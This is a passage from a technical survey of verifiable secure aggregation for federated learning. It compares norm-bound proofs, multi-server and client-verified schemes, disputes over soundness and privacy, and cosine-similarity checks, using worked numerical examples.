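For an update of length L, the sum of the k squared projections, divided by L², follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom and mean k. The server accepts the update if the sum is at most B² · γ, ignoring a small allowance for rounding. Zhu and colleagues choose γ so that an honest update of length exactly B fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. For k = 1,000, γ is about 1,702, so the threshold is 70% above the average sum for such an update.

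This protects honest clients but gives attackers some leeway. If a malicious update is c times as long as the bound, the probability that the server accepts it is at most

Pr[ χ²ₖ < (√γ + 3√(k·d) / (2M))² / c² ]

plus a negligible amount. Here d is the number of coordinates, and M is the factor by which the clients scale the multipliers before rounding them to whole numbers. With k = 1,000, a million coordinates and M = 2²⁴, the rounding term is about 0.003, compared with 41 for √γ, so it hardly matters.

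For an update 1.3 times as long as the bound, the formula gives the probability that a chi-square variable with 1,000 degrees of freedom is below 1,702 / 1.69 ≈ 1,007. This threshold is slightly above the mean, so the probability is a little over half. The table gives the results for other lengths.

| Length relative to the bound | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 99.99% |
| 1.3 | 57% |
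| 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | about 10⁻⁹ |

An attacker can therefore exceed the bound by 20% with almost no risk of rejection, but not by 50%. Zhu and colleagues measure this leeway by multiplying a malicious update's length by its chance of acceptance. The highest product an attacker can achieve is 1.24 times the bound with 1,000 projections, 1.13 times with 3,000 and 1.08 times with 9,000, but more projections mean more work for both sides.

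Much of the leeway comes from the extremely low failure rate for honest clients. If the server were willing to reject one in a million honest updates that are exactly at the bound, it could lower γ to about 1,227. An attacker would then have an even chance of passing with an update 1.11 times as long as the bound, down from 1.3 times.

The leeway matters if the bound is close to a dangerous value. In the digit experiments by Sun and colleagues, a bound of 3 stopped a persistent attacker, but a bound of 5 did not. With RiseFL and a bound of 3, attackers could submit updates of length 3.6, but updates longer than 4.2 would almost never pass the check. The server could set a slightly lower bound to compensate, but more honest clients would then have to shrink their updates.

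RiseFL's random projections are safer than RoFL's shortcut of checking only a sample of coordinates, which usually misses a single enormous coordinate. In RiseFL, every coordinate contributes to every projection, so the chance of detection depends only on the update's Euclidean norm.

### Lattice-based proofs

All the proofs so far rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. Lattice cryptography relies on other problems, such as learning with errors, which means finding secret numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Ring learning with errors is a more structured version that allows faster computation.

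Lu and Lu (2025), in *LZKSA*, use the ring version to prove L-infinity and L2 bounds. They report that clients generate these proofs in about a thousandth of the time that RoFL and ACORN need. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adopt LZKSA in a larger system and describe how it works. The client sends

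C = a · s + x + t · n (modulo q)

where x is the update, a and t are public, s is a secret mask and n is small random noise. This masked update also serves as the commitment, so the client does not have to send a separate one.

To prove that a coordinate x is at most B, the client draws a blinding number m, receives a challenge e that is larger than B, and answers with S = m + e · x. The server accepts if S is at most (e + 1) · B in absolute value. For example, with B = 10 and e = 11, the limit is 120. If m is between 0 and 10, a coordinate of 10 gives an S between 110 and 120, which passes, while a coordinate of 11 gives at least 121 and fails.

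Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that this proof is neither sound nor zero-knowledge. The client chooses m, and the server's check limits only S. With m = −1, the coordinate of 11 gives 121 − 1 = 120 and passes.

The client only needs a rough guess of the challenge. If it chooses m = −1,000, the coordinate of 11 passes for every challenge from 48 to 1,010. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou also describe an attack with arbitrarily large coordinates, in which the client adjusts m to the challenge. A binding commitment would prevent this, but they argue that LZKSA's commitment is not binding because the client never proves that its noise is small. For example, if q = 101, t = 10 and a · s = 40, then 53 is a commitment to 3 with noise 1 and also to 7 with noise 41, since 40 + 7 + 410 = 457, which equals 53 modulo 101.

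They object that LZKSA isn't private because it omits rejection sampling, so the answers depend on the secrets and a server can recover the secrets by averaging. With the numbers above, a single answer is enough. An honest client with x = 7 and m = 4 answers 81, and dividing by the challenge of 11 gives 7 with a remainder of 4. A blinding number that is small enough for the bound to work therefore doesn't hide the coordinate.

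Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou are promoting a competing system, but anyone can verify their counterexample by hand. Liu and colleagues state that m is bounded, but the only checks they list for the L-infinity proof are a consistency equation and the limit on S, and neither enforces the bound on m. Unless LZKSA adds the missing checks, its speed is not comparable with that of RoFL or ACORN, because its proofs do not establish the same thing.

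TAPAS includes a lattice-based proof designed to avoid these problems. The challenge can only be −1, 0 or 1, which keeps the answers small. A cheating client could guess one challenge, so each client repeats the proof until the chance of guessing them all is negligible. The proof also uses large blinding numbers and rejection sampling.

As in ACORN's random projections, large blinding numbers make the proven limit looser than the intended one. The looseness normally grows with the square root of the vector's length. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou reduce it by dividing the vector into blocks and proving each block separately, so that the square root is of the block's length instead. For 262,144 coordinates in blocks of 1,024, it falls from 512 to 32.

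TAPAS restarts rejection sampling only for the blocks that fail. Each block succeeds half the time, so it takes about two attempts on average. If all the blocks had to succeed in the same attempt, sampling with 256 blocks would almost never work.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou consider the looser limit sufficient for most applications. This is doubtful for backdoors, since the safe and unsafe bounds in the digit experiments differed by less than a factor of two. They also offer a version that uses Bulletproofs to enforce the bound exactly, but it relies on discrete logarithms. Both versions need two servers that do not collude.

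### Guarantees and assumptions

The table compares what an accepted proof establishes about the rounded update. The last column lists the problems an attacker would have to solve to forge a proof.

| System | Norm | Guarantee | Security of the proof relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, all coordinates checked | L-infinity or L2 | exact | discrete logarithms |
| ACORN-detect | L-infinity or L2 | exact | discrete logarithms |
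| RiseFL, 1,000 projections | L2 | approximate, up to about 1.4 times the bound | discrete logarithms |
| TAPAS with Bulletproofs | L-infinity or L2 | exact | discrete logarithms |
| TAPAS with lattices | L-infinity or L2 | approximate, depends on block size | learning with errors, short integer solutions |
| LZKSA | L-infinity or L2 | claimed exact, but disputed | ring learning with errors |

A malicious client with a large quantum computer could forge proofs in the first four systems by computing discrete logarithms. Bell and colleagues describe a version of ACORN that masks updates using ring learning with errors, but its norm proofs still use Bulletproofs and would be equally vulnerable.

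Forged proofs matter only if the attacker has a quantum computer during training. Privacy is a more immediate concern, because someone could store the clients' messages now and decrypt them later. ACORN's vector commitments would still hide the updates, but the key exchange used to generate the masks would also have to be quantum-resistant. RoFL and RiseFL offer less protection, because their clients also publish gʳ, from which a quantum computer could calculate r and unmask the update.

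Lattice problems are meant to withstand quantum computers, but in November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This does not settle whether it weakens LZKSA, which uses structured lattices with its own parameters. TAPAS relies on lattices without this structure.

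## Who checks the proof, and what happens when it fails

A norm proof protects the model only if someone checks it and can deal with a client whose proof fails. An invalid norm proof is easy to handle because it comes with one client's update. Lycklama and colleagues specify that the server in RoFL discards that update and flags the client as corrupt. A wrong mask is harder to handle because the server in RoFL and ACORN-detect cannot tell which client used it.

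### Aborting or excluding the cheater

A protocol that only detects a wrong mask has to abort, and the server gets no sum. Disruption resistance allows the protocol to remove the cheater and complete the sum. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo et al., 2025) defines this property as a guarantee that, whatever the malicious clients do, the server obtains a sum that those clients could also have produced by submitting valid updates.

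Suppose A holds 5, C holds 9 and valid updates lie between 0 and 10. Whatever B does, the server must get a total between 14 and 24. Excluding B gives 14, the same as if B had submitted 0. A total of 74 or an abort would violate the definition.

B can block a protocol that only detects cheating by adding an arbitrary number to its mask whenever the server selects B. The server can try again with other clients, but the new attempt succeeds only if none of them is malicious. If a share α of the population is malicious and the server picks m clients at random, the probability that none of the m is malicious is about (1 − α)ᵐ.

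| Malicious share | 100 clients per round | 1,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |

If one failed proof aborts the whole round, then with 1% malicious clients and 1,000 clients per round, only about one attempt in 23,000 would succeed. If 20 hospitals all take part in every round, a single dishonest one can stop the training. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo et al., 2022) calls this a denial-of-service attack and requires the protocol to remove bad updates as well as detect them.

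The server can't safely find the culprit by leaving out one client at a time. If B shifts the total to 74 and the server repeats the aggregation without C, it gets 65. The difference, 9, is C's private update.

### Proofs on secret shares

Excluding a client is difficult because pairwise masks tie the clients together. *Prio* (2017), a system by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, avoids such masks by using two or more servers. The client splits each number into random shares that add up to it and sends one share to each server. For example, if arithmetic wraps around at 101, the client could split 5 into 72 and 34. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the servers' totals add up to the sum of the updates. If a client's update is invalid, the servers leave out its shares.

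No server sees the update, so the servers have to check it using only their shares. They can add shared numbers by each adding their own shares, but they normally have to communicate to multiply them, and a norm check needs one multiplication per coordinate. In Prio, the client does these multiplications and sends the servers shares of a proof that the results are correct.

For the update (3, 4), the client finds the polynomial f(t) = t + 2, which satisfies f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 4. Its square is h(t) = t² + 4t + 4, so h(1) = 9 and h(2) = 16 are the squares of the coordinates. The client sends the servers shares of the coefficients of h. Each server can calculate its share of f from its shares of the update, and its shares of the squares from its shares of h, without communicating with the other servers.

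The verifiers must also check that h is the square of f. They pick a random point, such as 5, and test whether h(5) = f(5)². Here h(5) = 49 and f(5) = 7, so the test passes. If the client had sent zeros for h to make its update look short, h and f² could agree at no more than two points. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that, in general, a false proof with M multiplications over a field of |F| numbers passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/|F|. For a million multiplications and a field of 2⁶⁴ numbers, this is about 10⁻¹³.

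The test requires the servers to do a single multiplication on shares, 7 · 7. The client helps by sending shares of random numbers a and b and their product c, for example 2, 3 and 6. The servers reveal 7 − 2 = 5 and 7 − 3 = 4, which hide the 7 because a and b are secret. They then use the identity

7 · 7 = 5 · 4 + 5 · 3 + 4 · 2 + 6

Since 5 and 4 are now public, each server can calculate its share of the right side alone.

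A client could also send a false c, which might cancel a constant error in h. To prevent this, the servers multiply the difference between f(5)² and h(5) by the random point and check that the result is zero.

The servers in *Prio* exchange only a few hundred bytes per submission. In a test with five servers around the world, *Prio* was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data without privacy protection, while a comparable system with ordinary zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower than the same baseline.

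The update stays private if at least one server is honest, but the proof is reliable only if all the servers check it honestly. The servers can also block the result. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues) notes that a Prio computation aborts and loses all its data if even one server crashes.

### PINE: a norm bound without a proof for every coordinate

A sum of squares on secret shares can wrap around, as it can on commitments. Earlier systems based on Prio prevented this by having clients share every bit of every coordinate, with each share taking up a full field element. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) puts the additional communication at more than 1,500%.

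PINE checks the length exactly without splitting the coordinates into bits. The servers first verify that the sum of the squared coordinates, after any wrap-around, is within the bound. The true sum must then be either within the bound or at least q, the size of the field. In a typical setting, the length limit is 2¹⁵ and q is about 2⁶⁴, so a vector whose sum wraps around must be at least 2³² long, or 131,072 times the limit.

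Even a crude test can distinguish such different lengths. As in ACORN, the test multiplies each coordinate by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. In the earlier example, where arithmetic wraps at 101 and the length limit is 5, the vector (10, 1) passes the first check because its squares add up to 101, which wraps to 0. But if the 10's multiplier is not zero, the random sum has an absolute value of at least 9. For the valid vector (3, 4), the absolute value is at most 7. If half the multipliers are zero, a limit of 8 therefore rejects (10, 1) half the time and never rejects (3, 4). The probability that 20 repetitions would all miss the bad vector is about one in a million.

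The client needs to prove range limits only for these few sums. The table shows how much communication the proof adds beyond sending the shares.

| Coordinates | Earlier systems | PINE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 1,500% | 22% |
| 100,000 | over 1,500% | 3.18% |
| 1 million | over 1,500% | 0.49% |
| 10 million | over 1,500% | 0.13% |

These percentages are relative to a fairly large base. At 64 bits per coordinate, a million coordinates take 8 MB even without a proof, compared with about 3.4 MB in the ACORN setting described earlier. The settings differ because the PINE field is large enough to sum vectors from millions of clients, while the ACORN example has 500.

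Rothblum and colleagues also offer a simpler version in which the servers' view may depend slightly on the update. It adds only 4.77% to communication at 10,000 coordinates. At 10 million, it needs larger field elements, which raise the added communication to 12.63%.

In both versions, a malicious server does not learn the update as long as the other server follows the protocol and does not collude with it.

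### ELSA: clients prepare the servers' work

Servers can check norms faster with suitable random numbers prepared in advance, but generating these together takes a lot of communication. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) has the clients generate them instead.

An ELSA client splits each bit of its update between two servers. The number of bits limits the size of a coordinate. The servers then have to turn the shares of the bits into shares that they can add up. If a bit x has the shares x₀ and x₁, they use

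x = x₀ + x₁ − 2 · x₀ · x₁

For example, the shares 1 and 1 stand for the bit 0, and the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The servers need to communicate only to compute the product.

To help the servers compute the squares in the norm check, the client supplies shares of a random number and its square. If the random number is 2 and a coordinate is 7, the servers reveal the difference, 5, and calculate 7² as 5² + 2 · 5 · 2 + 2² = 49. Since a malicious client might supply a false square, the servers use up one such pair to verify another. They then compare the sum of the squares with the bound and reveal only whether the update passes.

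ELSA protects privacy even if one server is malicious. The client knows its own shares and the random numbers it supplied, so it can predict the messages the servers should exchange about its update. It sends the servers a short digest of these messages, so the honest server can notice any deviation. This protection increases the running time by 7% to 25%.

A malicious server could also exclude every honest client except one and read that client's update from the result. The honest server therefore reveals a sum only if it includes at least a set number of updates.

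In ELSA, a malicious server can change the sum or let an oversized update through. *AlphaFL*, by Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, considers ELSA's protection incomplete. In its two-server system, every shared number x comes with shares of k · x, where k is a secret key split between the servers. A server that adds 1 to x would also have to add k to k · x to avoid detection, but it doesn't know k. AlphaFL takes 25% to 79% longer than ELSA, and a malicious server can still force an abort.

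More servers can prevent such aborts. Su and colleagues guarantee that the aggregation finishes and includes every honest client's input if fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, so tolerating one malicious server requires at least four in total.

### EIFFeL: clients check each other

EIFFeL uses Prio's proofs with a single server. The other clients act as the verifiers, and some of them may be malicious.

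Each client splits its update and its proof with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a secret in a polynomial. For example, a client can hide 5 in the line 5 + 2x and give six other clients, who act as verifiers, its values at x = 1 to 6, which are 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17. Any two values determine the line, but a single value reveals nothing about the 5. If a malicious verifier reports 12 instead of 9, the other five values lie on one line, so the server can correct the error.

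With m malicious clients out of n, EIFFeL uses polynomials that take m + 1 shares to reconstruct. It requires m to be below (n − 1)/3, rounded down, so a group of 100 clients can contain up to 32 malicious ones.

A malicious client might send invalid shares to some verifiers, and a malicious verifier might falsely report an honest client. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues resolve such disputes by counting complaints:

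- **More than m complaints about a client:** at least one comes from an honest verifier, so the server excludes the client.
- **Between 1 and m complaints:** the accused client publishes the disputed shares. If they are valid, the verifiers use them, and otherwise the server excludes the client. An honest client reveals at most m shares this way, too few to reconstruct its update.
- **More than m complaints from one verifier:** at least one accuses an honest client, so the server excludes the verifier.

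Even a malicious server cannot learn an honest client's update, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the server checks updates honestly because its operator wants a good model. If the server excludes an honest client, that client can prove it from the public record, and the other clients then abort.

The main drawback is the amount of communication, because each client sends a share of its whole update to every other client. Bell and colleagues report 94 MB per client for 100 clients and 10,000 coordinates. They extrapolate this to 240 GB for 1,000 clients and about 262,000 coordinates, compared with about 1 MB in ACORN-detect.

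### The dispute over non-colluding servers

Two-server systems depend on the servers not colluding. If the servers combine their shares, they can read every update without any client noticing.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who all worked at Meta during the project (one as an intern and one part-time), call this arrangement unrealistic for federated learning. If Meta trained a model on its users' data, an independent organisation would have to run the second server and do as much computation as Meta. They think this would make sense only if both organisations wanted the model. Ma and colleagues add that a company can rarely isolate two of its own servers from each other convincingly, and that external servers create engineering work and operational risks.

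Rathee and colleagues concede that splitting trust between servers is theoretically somewhat weaker than relying on a hard mathematical problem, but consider it much more practical. They point to Firefox telemetry and the analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications as existing deployments of distributed trust. Su and colleagues say that Apple, Google, Mozilla and the non-profit ISRG have deployed Prio. Rothblum and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, give the closest to a first-hand account. They write that Prio's approach is in practical use and forms the basis of a draft internet standard at the IETF.

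These deployments show that companies can find a second operator, even one that has no use for the results. But the named examples collect statistics rather than train models. The objection about the second server's workload is stronger for model training, where each client may send a million numbers in every round. PINE makes the proofs small, but both servers still have to receive and process the updates.

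The single-server approach has also been used in practice. Bell and colleagues, most of them at Google, cite large-scale deployments of secure aggregation for predictive typing. These deployments are evidence for hiding updates with one server, but not for the norm proofs that ACORN adds.

A single-server design must also assume limited collusion, meaning that the server does not control too many clients, because their shares or masks would help it uncover the others' updates. Neither one server nor two is clearly better in every setting, and Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, who wrote Armadillo with two others, later designed TAPAS for two servers.

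### ACORN-robust: neighbours expose wrong masks

ACORN-robust keeps the single server and the pairwise masks but lets the server exclude a cheater. Each client shares masks only with a small group of neighbours, which grows logarithmically with the number of clients. Two neighbours must send the server identical commitments to the mask they share. In the toy group, a client that commits to the mask 4 sends 2⁴ = 16. If its neighbour commits to 10 instead, the server receives 12, the remainder of 2¹⁰, and detects the mismatch.

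The clients also split the seeds of their masks into shares. The server may later need these shares to remove a cheater's masks, so it has to know that they are correct. To make them checkable, clients commit to the coefficients of the polynomial that hides each seed. If the polynomial is 5 + 2x, the commitments in the toy group are 9 (for 5) and 4 (for 2). The neighbour at x = 1 should receive the share 7. Anyone can calculate the commitment to this share as 9 · 4, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, as does 2⁷.

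Comparing masks works only if at least one of the two neighbours is honest. Bell and colleagues therefore require clients to commit to shares of their randomness before they know who their neighbours will be. The server then keeps excluding cheaters until the remaining masks cancel.

The whole protocol takes 6 + O(log n) communication rounds for n clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 clients, it finishes within 9 rounds in 90% of runs if 1% of clients are malicious, and within 13 rounds if 10% are.

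Checking the shares may also burden the server. For 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues estimate that it takes 40 seconds with 40 neighbours per client, but 10 minutes with 30. Each estimate involves 1.6 to 1.8 million similar operations, so the actual time is unclear.

Excluding clients this way creates a privacy risk. Ordinary secure aggregation lets the server remove either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both (see the background section). To exclude a cheater, the ACORN-robust server obtains both masks and can then read the cheater's update. A malicious server could read an honest client's update by falsely accusing that client. Bell and colleagues therefore claim privacy only against a semi-honest server. Ma and colleagues suggest that the server could attach proof of each accusation, though this would require more communication.

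### Armadillo: add the updates first, then the keys

Armadillo replaces the pairwise masks with encryption in two layers. In the outer layer, each client encrypts its update x with its own secret key s:

y = A · s + e + Δ · x (modulo q)

Here A is a public matrix, e is small random noise and Δ is a large public number that keeps the update separate from the noise. Adding two such ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the updates under the sum of the keys.

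The following example uses single numbers, with A = 37, Δ = 100 and q = 10,000.

| Client | Update x | Key s | Noise e | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 120 | 3 | 4,943 |
| B | 3 | 250 | −4 | 9,546 |
| Sum | 8 | 370 | −1 | 14,489, wraps to 4,489 |

If the server learns that the keys add up to 370, it subtracts 37 · 370, which wraps to 3,690, and gets 799. Rounding this to the nearest hundred removes the noise and gives 800, so the updates add up to 8.

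The inner layer gives the server the sum of the keys. This is a much smaller task than adding the updates, because a key has 256 numbers even if the update has a million. Each client uses packed secret sharing to split its key among a sampled group of helper clients. This hides all 256 numbers in one polynomial, so each helper receives only one share from each client. Each helper adds up the shares it received, and the server reconstructs the sum of the keys from these totals.

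The protocol takes three communication rounds:

1. Every client sends its encrypted update and its proofs to the server, along with an encrypted share of its key for each helper.
2. The server discards clients with invalid proofs and forwards the other clients' shares. The helpers check them and report invalid ones.
3. The server sends the helpers a list of the cheaters. The helpers leave out those clients' shares and send their totals.

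The proofs show that the update meets the norm bound, that the client encrypted it correctly, and that the shares belong to the committed key. Most of these conditions are linear equations. For example, three shares lie on one line if the first minus twice the second plus the third is zero. The shares 7, 9 and 11 pass this test, but 7, 12 and 11 do not.

### Why the helpers have to agree

A client could still pass the proofs and then send one helper a different share from the one it committed to. Suppose three clients use the polynomials 5 + 2x, 3 + x and 1 + 4x, so their keys are 5, 3 and 1. The third client sends a valid share to helper 1 and an invalid one to helper 2. Helper 1 adds up all three shares, 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, while helper 2 leaves out the invalid share and gets 9 + 5 = 14. The line through these totals gives a key of 18, but the correct answer is 9 with the third client or 8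 without it.

Helper 2 therefore has to report the bad share, and the server has to check the report. Clients encrypt the shares with the helpers' public keys and send them through the server, so the server already has the ciphertext. The helper reveals the decrypted share, and the server encrypts it again and compares the result with that ciphertext, so a malicious helper can't invent a bad share. It can still send a false total in the last round, but the server corrects such errors the same way as in EIFFeL.

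Armadillo requires dropouts and corrupted clients together to make up less than a third of the clients in the round, and the same holds among the helpers. A group with 20% dropouts and 10% corrupted clients meets this condition, but one with 25% and 10% does not. The number of helpers must also exceed

256 / (1 − δ − 3η)

where δ is the share of helpers that drop out and η is the share that are corrupted. With 5% of each, just over 320 helpers are enough. With 3% dropouts and 30% corrupted helpers, Armadillo would need more than 3,600. The tests by Ma and colleagues use 512 helpers, which is a large group compared with the 500 to 2,000 clients per aggregation.

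The choice of helpers also has to be fair, because a server that chose them itself could pick its accomplices. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing them with a public source of randomness or a separate sampling protocol.

Fewer communication rounds matter because the server waits for slow clients in each round. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose about 3.3% of clients per round over three rounds, but less than 0.8% per round over 13, so the server must wait longer in each round. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues estimate 12 seconds of waiting for Armadillo and 90 to 130 seconds for ACORN-robust. Armadillo clients spend one or two additional seconds on proofs. The comparison relies on estimates for ACORN-robust, which Bell and colleagues did not implement.

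### Claims of privacy against a malicious server

Armadillo never reveals an individual client's key to the server, even when the client cheats, but Ma and colleagues claim privacy only against a semi-honest server. The table compares Armadillo with the other systems.

| System | Who checks the updates | Condition for privacy | After a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | two or more servers | at least one honest server | exclusion |
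| PINE, ELSA | two servers | one honest server, the other may be malicious | exclusion |
| EIFFeL | other clients and the server | less than a third of clients malicious, server may be malicious | exclusion |
| RoFL | server | limited share of clients malicious, server may be malicious (disputed) | exclusion for a bad norm proof, abort for a bad mask |
| ACORN-detect | server | limited share of clients malicious, server may be malicious (disputed) | abort |
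| ACORN-robust | server and neighbours | limited share of clients malicious, server semi-honest | exclusion |
| Armadillo | server and helpers | limited share of clients malicious, server semi-honest | exclusion |

Ma and colleagues argue that the privacy claims for RoFL and ACORN-detect fail under rigorous analysis once clients have to prove that their updates are valid. Their objection concerns the usual way of proving privacy, which is to show that a simulator given only the sum of the updates can produce messages that look real to the server. If it can, the real messages reveal nothing beyond the sum.

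A malicious server can decide which clients to treat as dropouts after it receives the masked updates. The simulator therefore has to send masked updates before it has the total they should add up to, and adjust the masks later. In the usual proofs, it can adjust the masks because they come from a hash function or pseudorandom generator whose outputs it may choose afterwards. For example, if it has sent 16 for client A and later needs A's update to be 5, it sets A's mask to 11.

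Input validation prevents this adjustment, because each client also commits to its mask. If the simulator has committed to a mask of 30, it cannot change the mask to 11 without breaking the commitment. Ma and colleagues say that commitments with special properties could resolve the conflict, and that other protocols may still achieve privacy against a malicious server.

The objection points to a gap in the security argument, not a way to read anyone's update. It is most convincing for RoFL, where clients send gʳ, which fixes the mask completely. ACORN's commitments are perfectly hiding, which may give a simulator more freedom.

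The two teams also disagree about whether a security proof exists. Ma and colleagues write that neither RoFL nor ACORN-detect came with a formal one, while Bell and colleagues say that the full version of their paper proves ACORN-detect secure. They say this proof closely follows the one for an earlier protocol without input validation. The objection applies to that kind of proof, so its existence does not settle the dispute.

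To guard against a server that sends different models to different clients, Armadillo's clients can send the helpers a hash of the model they received. The helpers then take a majority vote and exclude clients whose hashes differ.

### A repair to ACORN-detect

Ma and colleagues found that ACORN-detect can fail even when everyone is honest. Clients first send their masked updates and mask commitments, and later send the answers that jointly prove the masks correct. The server decides whose updates to include when it receives the masked updates. If one of these clients disconnects before sending its answer, the joint proof fails and the server aborts.

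The repair moves the joint proof into a separate communication round before the server decides which clients to include. The server then includes only clients that have sent both their commitment and their answer. This adds a round that the original design did not have, bringing the total to seven. The repair restores the protocol's tolerance of dropouts but does not settle the dispute about malicious servers.

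## Checks that look at more than size

A server that can exclude invalid updates must still define which updates are valid. A norm bound limits an update's size but not its direction, so a client can reverse every sign in its honest update and still pass. Checks on direction or accuracy are meant to catch such updates, but they require a trusted update or test data for comparison.

### Comparing an update with a trusted one

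Cosine similarity measures how closely an update u points in the same direction as a reference update r:

cos(u, r) = (u · r) / (‖u‖ · ‖r‖)

Here u · r is the inner product. The result is 1 if u and r point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server usually obtains r by training the current global model on a small dataset that it trusts.

Suppose r is (3, 4), the norm bound is 5, and the server also requires a positive cosine.

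| Update | Length | Inner product with r | Cosine | Norm check | Direction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 | passes | passes |
| (3, −4) | 5 | −7 | −0.28 | passes | fails |

FLTrust, a robust aggregation rule that Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2020, uses the cosine as a weight. The server sets negative cosines to zero, rescales every update to the length of r and takes the weighted average. The rescaling also limits size, since (40, 30) has the same effect as (4, 3). But the server has to see the individual updates to apply FLTrust.

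### Clients that prove their own weights

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, adapt FLTrust to encrypted updates. Their encryption scheme, Paillier, lets a server add encrypted numbers but not multiply them together, so the server can't compute a cosine. Each client therefore computes its own weight and proves that it did so correctly. The system uses two servers that must not collude:

1. The key server trains on its reference data and sends the reference update to every client. It also generates the encryption keys and the Groth16 parameters.
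2. Each client computes its cosine, then rescales its update and multiplies it by the cosine. It encrypts both the cosine and the weighted update.
3. The client sends the ciphertexts to the aggregation server with a Groth16 proof that the weight, the multiplication and the encryption are correct.
4. The aggregation server checks the proofs and adds up the valid ciphertexts.
5. The key server decrypts the two totals and divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the cosines.

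For example, a client with the update (4, 3) encrypts 0.96 and (3.84, 2.88). A client whose update equals the reference encrypts 1 and (3, 4). The totals are 1.96 and (6.84, 6.88), so the average is about (3.49, 3.51).

Fan and colleagues report that proving took 8.4 seconds and encryption took 76 seconds on a desktop computer for a model with 304,000 parameters. The proof is 803 bytes, but the encrypted update is 128 MB. With 19,000 parameters, a training round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds when the server computed the weights under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows multiplication.

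The proving time is suspiciously short. Proving a computation normally takes much longer than performing it, but the encryption this proof is supposed to cover took nine times as long as the proving. Groth16 was also far slower in the RoFL tests, even with far fewer coordinates. The detailed protocol lists only the reference update as a public input to the proof, not the ciphertexts. If the measured proof did not cover the encryption, a client could prove the weight of one update and encrypt a different one.

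Fan and colleagues measured speed and bandwidth but did not test any attacks. They rely on FLTrust's reported ability to withstand more than 90% malicious clients, and argue that an arbitrary update would have a low cosine similarity and therefore receive little weight.

### Weighted sums with a single server

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) avoids the second server by using functional encryption. In this kind of encryption, a decryption key reveals only a chosen function of the encrypted data, in this case the weighted sum of the clients' models.

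For example, in the toy group from the background section, each client encrypts a number x as 2ˣ · 3ˢ, where s is its secret key, and keeps the remainder after division by 23.

| Client | Number x | Key s | Ciphertext | Weight y | s · y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 20 |

The server raises each ciphertext to the client's weight and multiplies the results to get 2 · 16² = 512, which reduces to 6. The clients jointly give the server the sum of the last column, which is 24 and wraps to 2 because exponents wrap at 11. The server then divides 6 by 3² to get 16, which is 2⁴, so the weighted sum is 4. The real scheme hides the combined key in a group element, but the cancellation works the same way.

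The weight is

y = (x · r) / (x · x)

where x is now the client's whole vector and r is the server's reference. This formula avoids the square roots in the cosine, which are awkward to prove. Yet y · x is exactly the weighted vector that FLTrust would use. For the vector (40, 30) and the reference (3, 4), y is 240 / 2,500 = 0.096, and y · x is again (3.84, 2.88). The client proves the weight in zero knowledge and reveals y to the server. Cai and colleagues consider this leak negligible because y is a single number.

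However, the proof covers the product of a client's ciphertexts but not each one separately. A client could multiply one ciphertext by a random group element and divide another by the same element. The product would be unchanged and the proof would still pass, but the server could not decrypt those two coordinates of the sum. Decryption also requires a key share from every client, so a client can block the aggregation by refusing to send a valid one.

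With 20% of the clients malicious, Cai and colleagues tested random models, random models scaled up by the number of clients, and an adaptive attack designed against each aggregation rule. Random models reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%, and accuracy stayed high under the other two attacks. A label-flipping attack by 10% of the clients had little success, although training on CIFAR-10 converged slowly.

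These results are more informative than the accompanying robustness theorem. The theorem guarantees only that, in the long run, the model's distance from the optimal model is at most twice the optimal model's length. If the optimal model is (3, 4), even (−3, −4) satisfies this guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the clients' data and the server's reference data come from the same distribution.

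For one training round on MNIST digits, each client took 88 seconds to encrypt its update and produce the weight proof. The server took almost 27 minutes to verify and aggregate the results. The tests ran on a laptop, so server hardware would be faster.

### Selecting clients before they upload

Veri-CS-FL, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses proofs to choose which clients upload their models. The server trains a benchmark model and sends it to the clients. Each client replies with the cosine similarity between its own model and the benchmark, a hash of its model, and a Groth16 proof. The server verifies the proofs, asks the highest-ranked clients for their models, and checks those models against the hashes. The server sees the selected models in full, so the proofs save bandwidth but hide only the models that are not selected.

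The cosine here compares whole models, which can hide the direction of an update. Suppose the global model is (100, 100) and the benchmark is (101, 100). A malicious client that moves the model in the opposite direction, to (99, 100), still has a cosine of 0.99995, whereas the cosine between the two updates would be −1. Ranking can still separate the models, but a rule that rejects only negative cosines would accept the malicious one. VFEFL has the same problem because its formula also uses whole models.

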